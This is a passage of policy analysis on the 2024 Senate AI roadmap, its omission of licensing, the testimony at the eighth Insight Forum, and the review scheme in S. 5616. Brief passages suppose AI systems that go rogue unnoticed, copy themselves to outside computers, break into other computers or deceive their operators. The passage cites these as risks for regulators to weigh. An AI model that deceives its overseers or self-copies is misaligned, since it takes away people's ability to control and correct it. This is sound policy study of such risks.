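- "AI Grand Challenge" programs for hard problems in science, engineering and medicine
- AI testing facilities at NIST, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (a new office within NIST that tests advanced models) and overdue work on NIST's buildings
- staff, computer systems and data analysis for the Bureau of Industry and Security

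Smaller items included election security grants and new software for federal agencies. Heinrich was particularly interested in the research resource. In July 2023, he had introduced the CREATE AI Act to establish it, and his office's *Heinrich, Schumer, Rounds, Young to Host Press Conference* traces the idea to the commission.

The senators assigned no amount to any of the twelve priorities, so Congress could have given the AI Safety Institute $10 million or $1 billion and still followed the roadmap. The commission had proposed more specific amounts, such as $25 million a year for NIST's AI testbeds, which is less than a tenth of one percent of $32 billion.

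The roadmap's list also goes beyond NSCAI's proposal. The commission wanted $32 billion for AI research and development, while the senators wrote "AI innovation" and included building work, election grants and government software. They left out the commission's plan for a National Technology Foundation, a new agency with an eventual budget of $20 billion a year that would have handled part of the AI research money. Without it, existing agencies would have had to manage roughly a tenfold increase in funding. The commission had raised a similar concern about chip research, advising that funding should rise only as "absorptive capacity" did.

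The roadmap's most important funding items for licensing are NIST, the AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security. The roadmap would have paid for many of the specialists that the April framework's oversight entity needed. But it gave the testers no authority over releases, so even a well-funded AI Safety Institute could examine an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. A supporter of licensing could reasonably have seen the funding as a first step, since no agency can run a licensing scheme without people who can test models.

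The defense priorities also overlap with the April framework. The senators wanted money for testbeds and model evaluation tools at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. They also wanted several departments to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse. They accepted that extreme risks deserved government attention, but this part of the roadmap proposed publicly funded research and preparation, with no new duty for developers.

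### "Safeguarding Against AI Risks"

The senators began this part by encouraging companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". They do not ask developers to hold back a model anywhere else in the roadmap.

Suppose a company finishes training a large model and finds that it gives some help with a biological weapon. Under the April framework, the company could get a license only if an evaluation showed that its safeguards were sufficient. Under the roadmap, the company would compare its results with whatever standard its industry had adopted and decide for itself whether to release the model. No official would check that decision, and the company would face no new penalty for releasing the model anyway.

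The request also depended on standards that barely existed in May 2024, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. The senators seem to have known this, because they also asked committees to support developing and standardizing testing methods. They mentioned red-teaming (in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses), controlled test environments, commercial auditing standards, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and standards for physical and cyber security.

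They suggested federal purchasing as one way to support such standards. If the government buys only tested systems, companies have a reason to test, although a developer with few government customers can ignore that incentive. The senators were firmer about purchasing than about release, writing under an earlier heading that the federal government "must ensure appropriate testing and evaluation" of the AI systems it buys.

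The roadmap's most important request to committees was to consider what the senators called a risk regime. They reported that experts had proposed several ways to decide which systems need attention. Some proposals used technical measures such as training compute or parameter count, and others classified systems by use. The senators preferred to focus on a system's capabilities. They wanted the regime to protect companies' proprietary information, allow continued innovation, follow the latest research and permit regular updates.

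Altman had also preferred capability thresholds in 2023. Such thresholds would close the April framework's gap in biology, because they could cover even a small protein-design model if it gave real help with a pathogen. They would also let officials exempt a huge model with no dangerous abilities.

But nobody can test a model before it exists, so it would be hard for a rule based only on capabilities to impose duties before training, such as the notice the April framework required.

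The senators anticipated part of this problem and encouraged committees to explore "proxy metrics that may be used in the interim" where tests cannot measure capabilities directly. They named no metric, but training compute is the obvious candidate. A committee could have adopted the 10^26 threshold as a temporary measure and still followed the roadmap.

The roadmap also did not say what a risk regime would require of a company whose model had dangerous capabilities. The company might have to get a license, notify an agency or run certain tests, or it might only be asked to follow voluntary guidelines. This omits the most contested part of the policy, since people who agree that capabilities are the right thing to measure can still disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

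The closest the senators came to the April framework was on pre-deployment evaluation. They asked committees to develop "an analytical framework that specifies what circumstances would warrant a requirement" for it. The wording suggests that they expected some circumstances to warrant one. But three more things would have to happen before the roadmap produced anything like the April license:

1. A committee would have to write the analytical framework.
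2. Congress would have to pass a law requiring evaluation in the circumstances that the framework identified.
3. The law would have to say that a developer cannot release a model until an agency approves the results.

The senators asked for the first step, left the second to later legislation, and did not mention the third. A law could easily include only the first two steps, requiring companies to evaluate their models but still allowing them to release models that do badly.

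The senators asked committees to investigate the policy implications of different release choices, from closed models to "fully open-source models", including the "full spectrum" between them. This is the roadmap's only reference to open-source AI. Unlike the April framework, with its tiers of license, the roadmap takes no position on these choices, though it recognizes that a company can offer many forms of access.

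The senators also asked committees to explore whether AI needed an Information Sharing and Analysis Center to connect companies with the federal government and help monitor risks. Banks, electric utilities and companies in other industries already use such centers to exchange warnings about attacks and weaknesses. An AI center could spread news of a dangerous flaw quickly, but companies generally join and share information by choice, and the center could not stop anyone from releasing a model.

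The only bill the senators asked committees to develop in this part would advance research on the risks from AI capabilities, including tools to help developers and users identify and manage those risks.

### AGI, export controls and classified models

Some of the strongest controls the senators raised are in the roadmap's national security section and would apply to models that a foreign adversary might obtain.

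The first relevant item is artificial general intelligence (AGI). The senators wrote that experts disagreed about what AGI is and how to tell whether a company had built it. They asked committees to define it better, estimate how likely it is and how serious the risks would be, and develop "an appropriate policy framework based on that analysis." Working out the definition and risks before the policy is sensible if there is plenty of time, but risky otherwise.

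The roadmap also asked for a framework for deciding "when, or if," the government should put export controls on powerful AI systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security already licenses sensitive exports, so such controls could have required some developers to get government permission to transfer their systems abroad, but not to release them domestically. That distinction would be hard to maintain for an open model, which anyone in the world can download. Existing export rules mostly exempt published material, so Congress or the bureau would have had to decide whether that exemption should cover the parameters of a powerful model.

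The senators also encouraged committees to examine whether the bureau needed new powers to deal with AI and whether building security mechanisms into high-end AI chips was feasible. The April framework's hardware rules were reporting duties instead, and they covered American customers too.

The harshest possibility was that the government would treat some AI systems as classified. The senators asked for a framework for deciding when a system would pose a grave enough risk in an adversary's hands to justify this. They suggested as a model the Energy Department's treatment of Restricted Data, a legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. Such information is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company and has never had access to government secrets.

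Applied to AI, this would go much further than the April license. A developer that trained a model above the line could not sell it to the public, and might have to bar its own employees from using it until they had security clearances. The senators did not recommend classifying any existing model or say where the line should be. But in making the request, they showed they were willing to have committees study very strict controls when the danger was a foreign power obtaining a model.

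Like the April framework, the Schumer roadmap warned that AI "has the potential to increase the risk posed by bioweapons". It asked committees to consider the recommendations of two national security commissions, including ways to prevent adversaries from acquiring what they would need for an AI-enhanced weapons program. It did not connect this warning to the evaluation of models before release.

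### What the senators asked of whom

The verbs in the roadmap show how far the senators had got with each subject:

| Verb | Who would act | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | Appropriations Committee, with others | $32 billion a year, including money for NIST, the AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Develop legislation | Relevant committees | Research on AI risks; protection against AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
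| Develop a framework | Relevant committees | When to require pre-deployment evaluation, control exports of a model or classify it; policy on AGI |
| Support | Relevant committees | Testing methods, auditing and security standards |
| Consider | Relevant committees | A capabilities-based risk regime; new liability standards |
| Explore or investigate | Relevant committees | Proxy metrics; an information-sharing center; open and closed release |
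| Test, and hold back failing systems | Companies | Any AI system that cannot meet industry standards |

The roadmap introduces almost every request, including the one for funding, with the word "encourages". This wording reveals little, because a working group cannot instruct a committee to do anything. The funding request differs from the others because it specifies an amount, a responsible committee and a legislative method. A committee that "considers" a risk regime can do what the senators asked by holding a single hearing.

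The senators were specific about rules when they agreed on them. They supported a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and listed what it should cover, including data security, consumers' rights and data brokers. They also cited six pending bills by number, on subjects such as small-business loans and the effect of automation on jobs. None of the provisions they cited would have required a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

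The roadmap does not mention licensing AI developers or their models, and the words "license" and "licensing" do not appear in its main text or appendix. The senators also did not propose that developers register with an agency or give notice before training a large model. The only notifications they raised concerned the development and deployment of fully autonomous weapons.

The roadmap does not argue against licensing either, and it mentions neither the April framework nor the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Altman attended the first Insight Forum, but the summary in the appendix records only a general agreement that government should encourage innovation and set guardrails. It does not show whether he or anyone else brought up licensing.

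Although the roadmap did not address licensing, the senators were open to restricting AI in other ways. They asked committees to consider banning its use for social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behavior, and to review whether other uses should be "either extremely limited or banned". For high-risk uses, they suggested that regulators might need to impose case-by-case requirements for transparency, explanation and testing. They were more willing to discuss firm limits on particular uses than on the release of general-purpose models, roughly the position IBM's Montgomery had taken in May 2023.

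### The authors' case for their approach

Schumer gave the fullest explanation on the Senate floor on May 15. He said "urgency, humility, and bipartisanship" governed the group's work. The urgency came from how fast the technology was advancing, and he cited a model released that week that could read facial expressions and translate speech in real time. The humility came from Congress's inexperience with AI, which he contrasted with its long record and expertise in health and defense. Bipartisanship meant compromise, and he said that "getting nothing done is a worse alternative."

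He also repeated his 2023 statement that innovation must be the "North Star" and divided innovation into two kinds. Transformational innovation would bring benefits such as a cure for cancer, and sustainable innovation would produce the guardrails to limit the damage. His examples of damage were displaced workers, biased systems and harm to creative workers, and he later added elections and privacy. He did not mention weapons or loss of control in the speech, although the roadmap covers weapons and its introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios."

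The other members made overlapping arguments. Young, a Republican, wanted to protect American leadership in AI while guarding against its risks. Heinrich, a Democrat, put more weight on guarding against the risks. In the joint press release, reprinted in Giant FM's *Over The Past Year, Young, Schumer, Rounds, & Heinrich Reveal Bipartisan Roadmap*, he said the roadmap "lays out the guardrails necessary to mitigate the risks of AI". This overstates what the roadmap does, since it mostly asks committees to work out what the guardrails should be.

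All four senators told Jalonick that they had sometimes disagreed on how to proceed but thought it essential to find consensus. The roadmap was meant to identify areas of agreement, which helps explain why it is more detailed on some topics than others. The senators reported broad support at the forums for more research money, but there was no such agreement on catastrophic risk. According to their summary of the eighth forum, some participants were very optimistic and others feared severe harm, and most agreed only that managing the risks would take more research and collaboration.

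Schumer also defended the lack of firm rules, telling the New York Times, "It's very hard to do regulations because AI is changing too ..." (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He added that the group had not wanted to rush. Yet on the Senate floor he argued that the same rapid change made action urgent, saying that the gap would grow the longer Congress waited.

The two positions can be reconciled. It makes some sense to move faster on money than on rules, because Congress can change a research budget every year, while a badly written law may stay in force for decades. But fast change in AI is a better argument against rigid rules than against rules in general. The senators had asked for a risk regime that allowed regular updates, and the April framework called for regular reviews of its compute threshold. Waiting is also risky if a dangerous model could arrive before the committees finish.

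Finally, Schumer repeated his point that committees write the bills. At the news conference, he said the roadmap was meant to "supplement, not supplant" their work, Ambrose reported. Rounds said he looked forward to seeing colleagues use their expertise through "regular order", the Senate's normal committee process, according to Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap*.

Schumer could cite the Rules Committee as one that was already acting on AI. On the day the roadmap came out, it approved three bills on AI in elections, including one to ban deceptive AI content meant to influence federal races. The Rules Committee had finished bills to vote on, but a committee that wanted to follow the roadmap on pre-deployment evaluation would first have had to decide which models needed it, who would do the testing and what should happen to a model that failed.

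## Why the roadmap left licensing out

Altman asked the Senate to require licenses in May 2023, two bipartisan groups of senators then proposed doing so, and the AI Working Group's roadmap did not mention the idea. As far as their published statements show, the working group's members, Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young, had never supported licensing, so the omission does not appear to be a retreat.

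### What the group had said before May 2024

Schumer's June 2023 speech called for guardrails but did not mention any approval that developers would need. On December 6, 2023, he opened the eighth Insight Forum, on long-term risks and doomsday scenarios, by saying the senators wanted to consider "what guardrails, if any" would prevent long-term harm (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). He went further at the end of the session, telling participants that "we must create and enforce guardrails" to stop unscrupulous companies from starting a race to the bottom (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, 2023). He applied this to long-term risks as well as to bias and misinformation, but did not say what the guardrails would be.

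His ambitions for legislation were already modest by then. Fortune (2023) reported that month that he called drafting comprehensive, bipartisan AI legislation "exceedingly ambitious." In early May 2024, he told an industry conference that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). Committees would write separate bills when they were ready, and he expected the first to be on elections.

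Colleagues of the Senate majority leader and some companies had proposed licensing, and with the roadmap it became less likely that he would take up their proposal. The Working Group had not proposed licensing itself, so leaving it out was not a retreat.

"Retreat" better describes what happened to enforcement. In December, Schumer said the government had to enforce guardrails against long-term risks. In May, his group asked companies to hold back systems that failed industry standards and left any binding rule to committees. The committees could still have written one, so this was more a postponement than a reversal, but Schumer's December remarks had given listeners reason to expect more.

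### How the group treated the April letter

Romney, Reed, Moran and King sent their letter to the Working Group on April 16, 2024, more than four months after the last forum and 29 days before the roadmap came out. They set their own deadline of May 17 for comments on their proposal. The Working Group, which had not promised to wait, published the roadmap two days before that deadline, before the four senators could revise their proposal in response to comments.

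The group does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter, and Miller and colleagues' long account of the roadmap on the day of its release does not mention it. The roadmap and the letter share some concerns, including AI-assisted biological weapons and testing before release, but both subjects had come up at the forums months earlier, so the overlap is not evidence that the letter had any effect. The eight senators may have discussed the letter privately.

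Attendance may be another reason the two efforts stayed separate. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California as the only senators besides the hosts who attended any of the eighth forum. Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Blumenthal and Hawley were all absent, though King had attended at least part of the November 29 forum on transparency and copyright a week earlier. The senators who cared most about licensing therefore missed the session at which experts argued for something very like it, although their staff may have attended.

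### What the eighth forum heard

Seventeen participants spent an hour on the risks and an hour on solutions. Schumer first gave each of them thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", their probabilities that artificial general intelligence would turn out disastrously or well. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave a p(doom) in the double digits, while several others said zero. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the zeros came almost entirely from people with a financial interest.

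Fifteen of the seventeen appear in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, so the public can check at least part of what the hosts heard. Two of the written statements describe what amounts to a license without calling it one.

Bengio (2023), a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, wrote in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that the government should be able to stop the development or deployment of advanced models. Developers of potentially dangerous systems would get authorization only if they showed, with scientific evidence, that the systems were safe enough. He compared this to a drug company's duty to prove that a new medicine is safe. He wanted developers to prove safety, rather than the government to find the danger, because this would give developers a strong reason to pay for safety research. His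 scheme was stricter than the April framework in requiring this proof before full training as well as before deployment. He also wanted a regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, to decide whether to publish a powerful model's parameters.

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, put the same burden on developers before release, and cited nuclear power, aviation and medicines as precedents. He admitted that "safe" is too vague to serve as a legal test. He proposed starting with obviously unacceptable behavior, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers, and requiring developers to prove that their systems will not do it. This would have given a licensing office something definite to check, but the proof would have been very hard to provide because, according to Russell, the internal workings of these models are largely impossible to understand.

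Two investors explicitly opposed licensing. Casado (2023), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that calls for AI licensing would lead to rules that the largest companies would exploit to the disadvantage of start-ups. His venture capital firm invests in such start-ups. He also defended open-source models because many people can inspect them for flaws, and claimed incorrectly that recent advances had "now solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, filed for the same session, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2023) called reverse-engineering the models "a very difficult problem" on which researchers had made some progress. Casado's case that open inspection makes regulation unnecessary depends on the claim that this problem was solved, but his argument about start-ups doesn't.

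*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) made the more careful case against licensing. Ng runs AI Fund, which builds and invests in AI companies. He wrote that large companies were exaggerating the dangers of AI to get licensing or reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He wanted the government to regulate applications, such as medical devices and lending software, rather than the underlying models. He argued that using a compute threshold is like regulating electric motors by horsepower, when either a large or a small motor can run the machinery in a weapons lab.

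Ng also tried to put a number on the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century. He multiplied three guesses:

- less than 0.1% that a leading system goes rogue with a goal that involves killing everyone
- less than 1% that other leading systems fail to notice or stop it
- less than 1% that it then gains the means to do so

The product is one in ten million. Ng said the calculation was meant to illustrate a method and that its assumptions were debatable. The result depends heavily on the second and third guesses, which have to assume that the first failure has already happened. A system capable of going rogue unnoticed might well share its flaw with systems that other companies trained in similar ways, and then 1% would be far too low. His estimate also leaves out the danger in the April framework, that a person could use AI to build a weapon. He reported that most of the biologists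 he had asked thought building one would remain hard even with AI's help.

Other statements would not have settled the licensing question for the hosts. Kaplan offered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments that grow stricter as models become more capable, as a prototype for later regulation, but did not ask for a license. Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable systems. Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, told the senators that the best way to deal with theoretical future risks was to address how AI was already harming Americans (Data & Society, 2023). She wanted enforceable rules for those existing harms. Omaar urged policymakers in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* to stay clear-eyed about grand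 and uncertain claims.

Bengio and Ng, the participants who disagreed most sharply, both asked for research. Bengio wanted urgent work on alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems do what their developers intend. Ng did not see how AI could cause extinction, but he wanted more money for NIST and the Energy Department to study which risks were real. The roadmap has counterparts to both requests but leaves out licensing, which they disagreed about.

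This is fairly good evidence that disagreement kept licensing out, though the written statements may make the opposition look stronger than it was in the discussion. Attendees told Miller that when someone suggested companies were using fear of AI as a cover for shutting out competitors, the others quickly rejected the idea. Casado and Ng had both made that argument in writing.

### Which explanations hold up

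The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's own account supports the same explanation. The group described the roadmap as a list of "areas of consensus" and said it was "not an exhaustive menu of policy proposals." The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* similarly concluded that the roadmap showed how little agreement there was on governing AI.

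But a rule of including only what everyone supported does not fully explain why the roadmap left licensing out. The senators asked committees to study several questions they had not agreed on, such as whether the government should treat some AI systems as classified. They could have asked a committee to consider licensing too, without endorsing it themselves. Perhaps the four could not agree even to raise the question, or thought their request for a "risk regime" already covered it. None of them seems to have said publicly why.

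**Deference to committees** is also well documented. Miller reports that after the last forum, Rounds told reporters it was time for the committees to "step in and say what they have an interest in." That makes the lack of a detailed licensing plan less surprising, but it does not explain why the senators gave committees fairly definite instructions on privacy law and none on licensing. Relying on committees is also somewhat ironic, since the roadmap's introduction explains that the group existed partly because AI does not fit any single committee's jurisdiction. A license for general-purpose models fits worse than most of the roadmap's other subjects.

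Critics' preferred explanation was **industry lobbying**. There is good evidence that industry had access. Miller counted 13 people from labor unions among the 127 who attended the first seven forums. The ninth forum, on national security, had 21 participants. Two came from civil liberties groups and one from a union, and most of the others came from technology and defense companies or had close ties to them. Chris Padilla of IBM also recalled to Roll Call that his colleague Christina Montgomery had told one of Schumer's briefings that the country did not need a licensing regime.

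The evidence for influence is much thinner. Roll Call, using data from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, reported that IBM and its subsidiaries spent $5.6 million lobbying Congress in 2023. That total covers every issue the company worked on, and nobody outside IBM can tell how much went toward AI, let alone licensing. The industry was also divided. OpenAI's chief executive had asked for licensing, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Anthropic did not ask for either outcome at the forum. If companies did keep licensing out of the roadmap, they were probably the ones that expected it to hurt them, but no participant has described that happening.

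**Competition with China** shaped the group's thinking. Schumer referred to China, its government or its investors eight times, by Miller's count, in his roughly 450-word opening remarks at the ninth forum. He then put the first questions to Eric Schmidt, whose commission had produced the $32 billion figure. *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023) lists American leadership and robust investment in defense AI among the session's points of agreement. At the eighth forum, Schumer had asked whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the development of artificial general intelligence, and Casado warned in his statement that heavy rules would hand the lead to China.

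All of this explains the roadmap's spending proposals better than its omission of licensing. Fear of foreign adversaries was also the April senators' main argument for a license, and it led the Working Group to bring up export controls and classification, so a senator worried about China could have supported or opposed a license.

The election calendar made any large bill unlikely in 2024, as Romney said in June about his own proposal. But it is a weak explanation for why the roadmap left licensing out, because the roadmap had no legal force and did not need floor time or 60 votes. The roadmap also described its recommendations as being for the 118th Congress "and beyond," so they were not limited to what could pass before November. The approaching election may have influenced what Schumer wanted first, since he named deceptive AI content in campaigns as the subject closest to legislation.

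Neither Rounds nor Young appears to have cited **Republican resistance to a new agency** as a reason, though it sounds plausible because two of the roadmap's four authors were Republicans and the group needed all four. Shortly before the seventh forum, Young said he had expected more disagreement about the role of government than the forums had produced, although the session on doomsday scenarios was still to come. Other Republicans had gone further than the group did. Graham wanted a licensing agency, Hawley co-wrote a licensing framework, and Romney and Moran signed the April letter. That letter also gave Congress the option of using an existing department, Commerce or Energy, so a senator could have supported licensing without supporting a new agency.

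The best-supported explanation is therefore a lack of agreement, combined with a process that left hard choices to committees. The other explanations may well be partly right, but the evidence for them is mostly what outsiders inferred from the result.

### How people received the roadmap

Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected reactions over the first two days in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* and found that most advocacy groups were unhappy with the roadmap. Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, called the closed forums "a dream scenario for the tech industry." Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, said the forums had worked as a stalling tactic. Evan Greer of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future said the roadmap read as if Sam Altman and lobbyists had written it. Greer's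 criticism is wrong on licensing, because the roadmap left it out even though it was the proposal Altman was best known for in the Senate. Demand Progress' *Statement on Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap* dismissed the roadmap as "31 pages of vague recommendations" and urged states to take the lead.

Few of these groups asked for a frontier-model license. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted protection against errors and discrimination in hiring, housing and policing. Public Citizen, a consumer organization, listed fraud, deepfakes and electricity demand among its concerns. The proposals closest to licensing came from Kak and West, who wanted companies to demonstrate that products are safe before releasing them, and from Public Knowledge, which has long wanted an expert regulator for digital platforms. The April framework would not have addressed most of the other complaints either.

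Business groups were pleased. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised the roadmap and said the company would help carry it out. Richards wrote that many of its recommendations matched what the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had long wanted, including research funding and easier immigration for skilled workers, although the Chamber thought the roadmap lacked an international strategy and a plan for hiring experts into government. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, welcomed the absence of a "one-size-fits-all federal agency." His comment shows that at least part of the industry noticed the omission and liked it, but not that the industry caused it.

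Free-market critics gave the roadmap mixed reviews. Londoño (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap*, praised it for moving away from talk of existential risk and relying on existing law. He objected to most of the spending and wanted Congress to let companies deduct research costs immediately instead. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, thought the roadmap still took apocalyptic risks too seriously, and singled out export controls and the idea of classifying AI systems.

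Not everyone who worried about catastrophe was disappointed by the roadmap. In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, the blogger thezvi complained that existential risk had received only part of the last two forums, and that the roadmap's authors had taken a number from Schmidt's commission and attached a wish list to it. But he thought the spending proposals were rather good, partly because they would pay for testing at NIST, which he considered badly underfunded.

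### Deferred or rejected

The most useful attempt to find a licensing requirement in the roadmap was *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), published on June 17 by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had organized the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The paper proposed details for the capabilities-based risk regime that the Senate working group had requested. The most advanced general-purpose systems would need independent audits, a license before release and monitoring afterward, and developers would have to prove that their systems were suitable for release. A new federal body would run the regime, perhaps starting within the Commerce or Energy Department.

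The institute used the group's interest in "proxy metrics" to justify several alternative triggers, any one of which would be enough. Its examples were 10^25 operations of training compute, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens of training data, or a particular score on a test of capabilities or risks. These would cover far more models than the April framework. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the April threshold, but the model would still need an audit and a license because it exceeds the 2-trillion-token trigger. The institute said lighter rules should apply to less capable systems, so it would presumably have adjusted these figures, but they would have given start-ups good reason to worry.

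The strongest defense of the senators who wrote the roadmap is that it does not rule out licensing. They asked committees to work out when the law should require evaluation before release, and an office that cannot yet measure dangerous capabilities would have trouble deciding fairly who gets a license. On this view, the senators sensibly left mandatory evaluation, and even licensing, to a later Congress that knew more.

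The defense is right about the text, but the roadmap set no deadline and did not say which committee should do the work. The Future of Life Institute, which praised much of the roadmap, feared that this would delay legislation until it was too late to be useful, especially with an election coming that could change both the Senate's priorities and its members. The April letter had already proposed a threshold, four risks and four possible agencies, and Schumer's group could have told committees to start there without endorsing any of it. Without that instruction, a committee that disliked mandatory evaluation could avoid working on it, and no senator would have to vote against it.

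## The bills that followed: review and a power to block

Romney, Reed, Moran and King dropped the license in S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). They introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, eight months after their letter to the AI Working Group, with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as a fifth sponsor. Under the bill, a developer would test a frontier model and notify a new office in the Commerce Department before releasing it. As in merger law, the office could review the model and prohibit its release after receiving notice, but the developer would not need the office's permission.

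The senators did not explain the change, though they did not hide it. Senator Maggie Hassan's office listed "a presumption of approval" among the bill's features and compared its evaluations to those of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which had been one of the April framework's four models for an oversight entity. Moran said the group had written the bill after getting feedback from the technology industry, the government and others, so companies' objections may have contributed to the change. The politics had also changed, because Donald Trump had won the November election on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Romney, who was about to retire, hoped the bill would start a discussion with the incoming administration, and a licensing requirement would have made that harder.

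### The office and the models it would cover

S. 5616 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within 180 days of becoming law. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would have run it. Eight agencies, including the Energy Department, NIST and the National Security Agency, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill combined two options from the April framework by placing the office in the Commerce Department and drawing staff from several departments.

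In April the senators had not said how the government would attract AI specialists. The bill let the under secretary hire up to 50 people outside the civil-service rules and set their pay. It authorized $50 million for the office over an unspecified number of years. At $500,000 each, 50 specialists would cost half of that in a year. An authorization only caps what a later spending bill can provide, so the office might have received less.

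The threshold stayed at 10^26 operations. A covered model had to be general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The April framework's gap in biology also remained. Every two years the Commerce Department would recommend changes to the definition, based on what models could do, but only Congress could change it. MIRI had asked for an agency that could change the threshold quickly.

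The definition covers only models "accessible to users in the United States", but before release a model is normally accessible only to its developer. If the definition is read literally, the duties that come before release might never apply. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make most of the bill pointless, but a developer could still argue for it.

The bill also counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer. A small firm that adapted another company's open model would therefore have to run the government's evaluation before releasing its own version. This is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' wish, repeated in the bill, not to keep out new entrants.

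### Taking a finished model through S. 5616

The company in the earlier example, which trains a general-purpose model on 100,000 chips and passes 10^26 operations after about 33 days, would have had to notify the April framework's oversight entity before training began. S. 5616 has no such requirement. The owner of a data center that can perform 10^20 operations a second must report its name and location, so officials would know about the cluster but not necessarily about the training run. This reporting rule closes the April framework's gap for a company such as Google that builds its own chips and data centers. Chip sellers and cloud providers have to check only their foreign customers.

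The bill sets firmer requirements for training than the April framework. The developer must follow the office's standards for red-teaming and the government's standards for cybersecurity, and must report that it has done so. In April, the senators wrote only that developers "could" have to report on the steps they took.

On day 34 the company has a finished model and wants to sell access to it. It must then run an evaluation that the office designed and the sponsors called a "take-home test". At this stage its position is not very different from that of a license applicant, who would also have to supply evidence. But the company grades its own model and sends in the results. Officials can ask for whatever else they need for a review, but the bill does not require them to test the model themselves or to send in an outside auditor, as MIRI had wanted.

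The test measures how much a model adds to the danger. The office must first set a baseline, which is how far someone could get toward a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without any covered model. Suppose a graduate student can complete four of ten steps toward a nerve agent with a search engine and an older chatbot, and seven with the new model. The test should find the increase of three steps. The April framework had not specified a baseline.

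The bill does not specify whether "a person" means a novice or a trained chemist. The same model might help one a great deal and the other hardly at all, so the under secretary would have to choose between them. The baseline excludes every model above the threshold, so a company could not defend its model by pointing out that a competitor's released model gives the same help. But the baseline includes models below the threshold. As those improve, a person could do more without a frontier model, so a large model could pass more easily even though it had become no safer.

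The bill forbids the office to require this test for any other risk. A model that deceives its operators or copies itself to an outside computer would matter under the bill only if that behavior created one of the five listed threats. Self-copying, for example, might count as a cyber risk. Otherwise, the senators did not address MIRI's main objection.

The company then sends the office written notice and its test results. The under secretary "may" start a review but does not have to. If the office does nothing, for example because it is busy or has no under secretary, the company can release the model, whereas an applicant for a license would have to keep waiting for an answer.

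If the office starts a review, it must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. The bill does not specify what makes a notice acceptable or set a deadline for accepting one. A cautious office could therefore delay the start of the 90 days by asking for more paperwork.

During the review, officials use a standard rubric to decide whether the developer has done enough to reduce the five risks. To prohibit the release, the under secretary must determine that the model "poses insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. If the test results were too ambiguous to show whether the safeguards would hold, a licensing office could refuse the application because the company had not shown that its model was safe enough. Under S. 5616, the company could release the model unless the office found it dangerous enough to stop. Even after such a finding, the under secretary "may" prohibit the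 release but is not required to.

A company that loses the review has protections that the April framework lacked. The office must notify it within five days of finishing the review and explain the decision. The company can ask for another review, which the office must treat as a priority and finish within 90 days. It can also appeal to the secretary of commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision. Both reviews and the appeal could take up to 280 days from the acceptance of the company's notice, not counting the time the company spends preparing its filings. The bill does not mention appeals to the courts, but ordinary administrative law would presumably allow them.

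Anyone who knowingly releases a model the office has prohibited faces up to ten years in prison. Other violations, such as skipping the evaluation or the notice, bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general can ask a federal court to enforce the law. A company with billions of dollars in revenue might be able to afford $365 million a year. The threat of prison would probably worry its executives more, but it applies only after the office has issued a prohibition.

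### Release during the 90 days

The bill does not expressly bar a company from releasing its model while a review is pending. The company must complete the evaluation before deployment and must notify the office if it is "seeking to deploy". The prohibition in the enforcement section covers only a model that the under secretary has already prohibited, so on this wording a company could release its model the same day it sends its notice.

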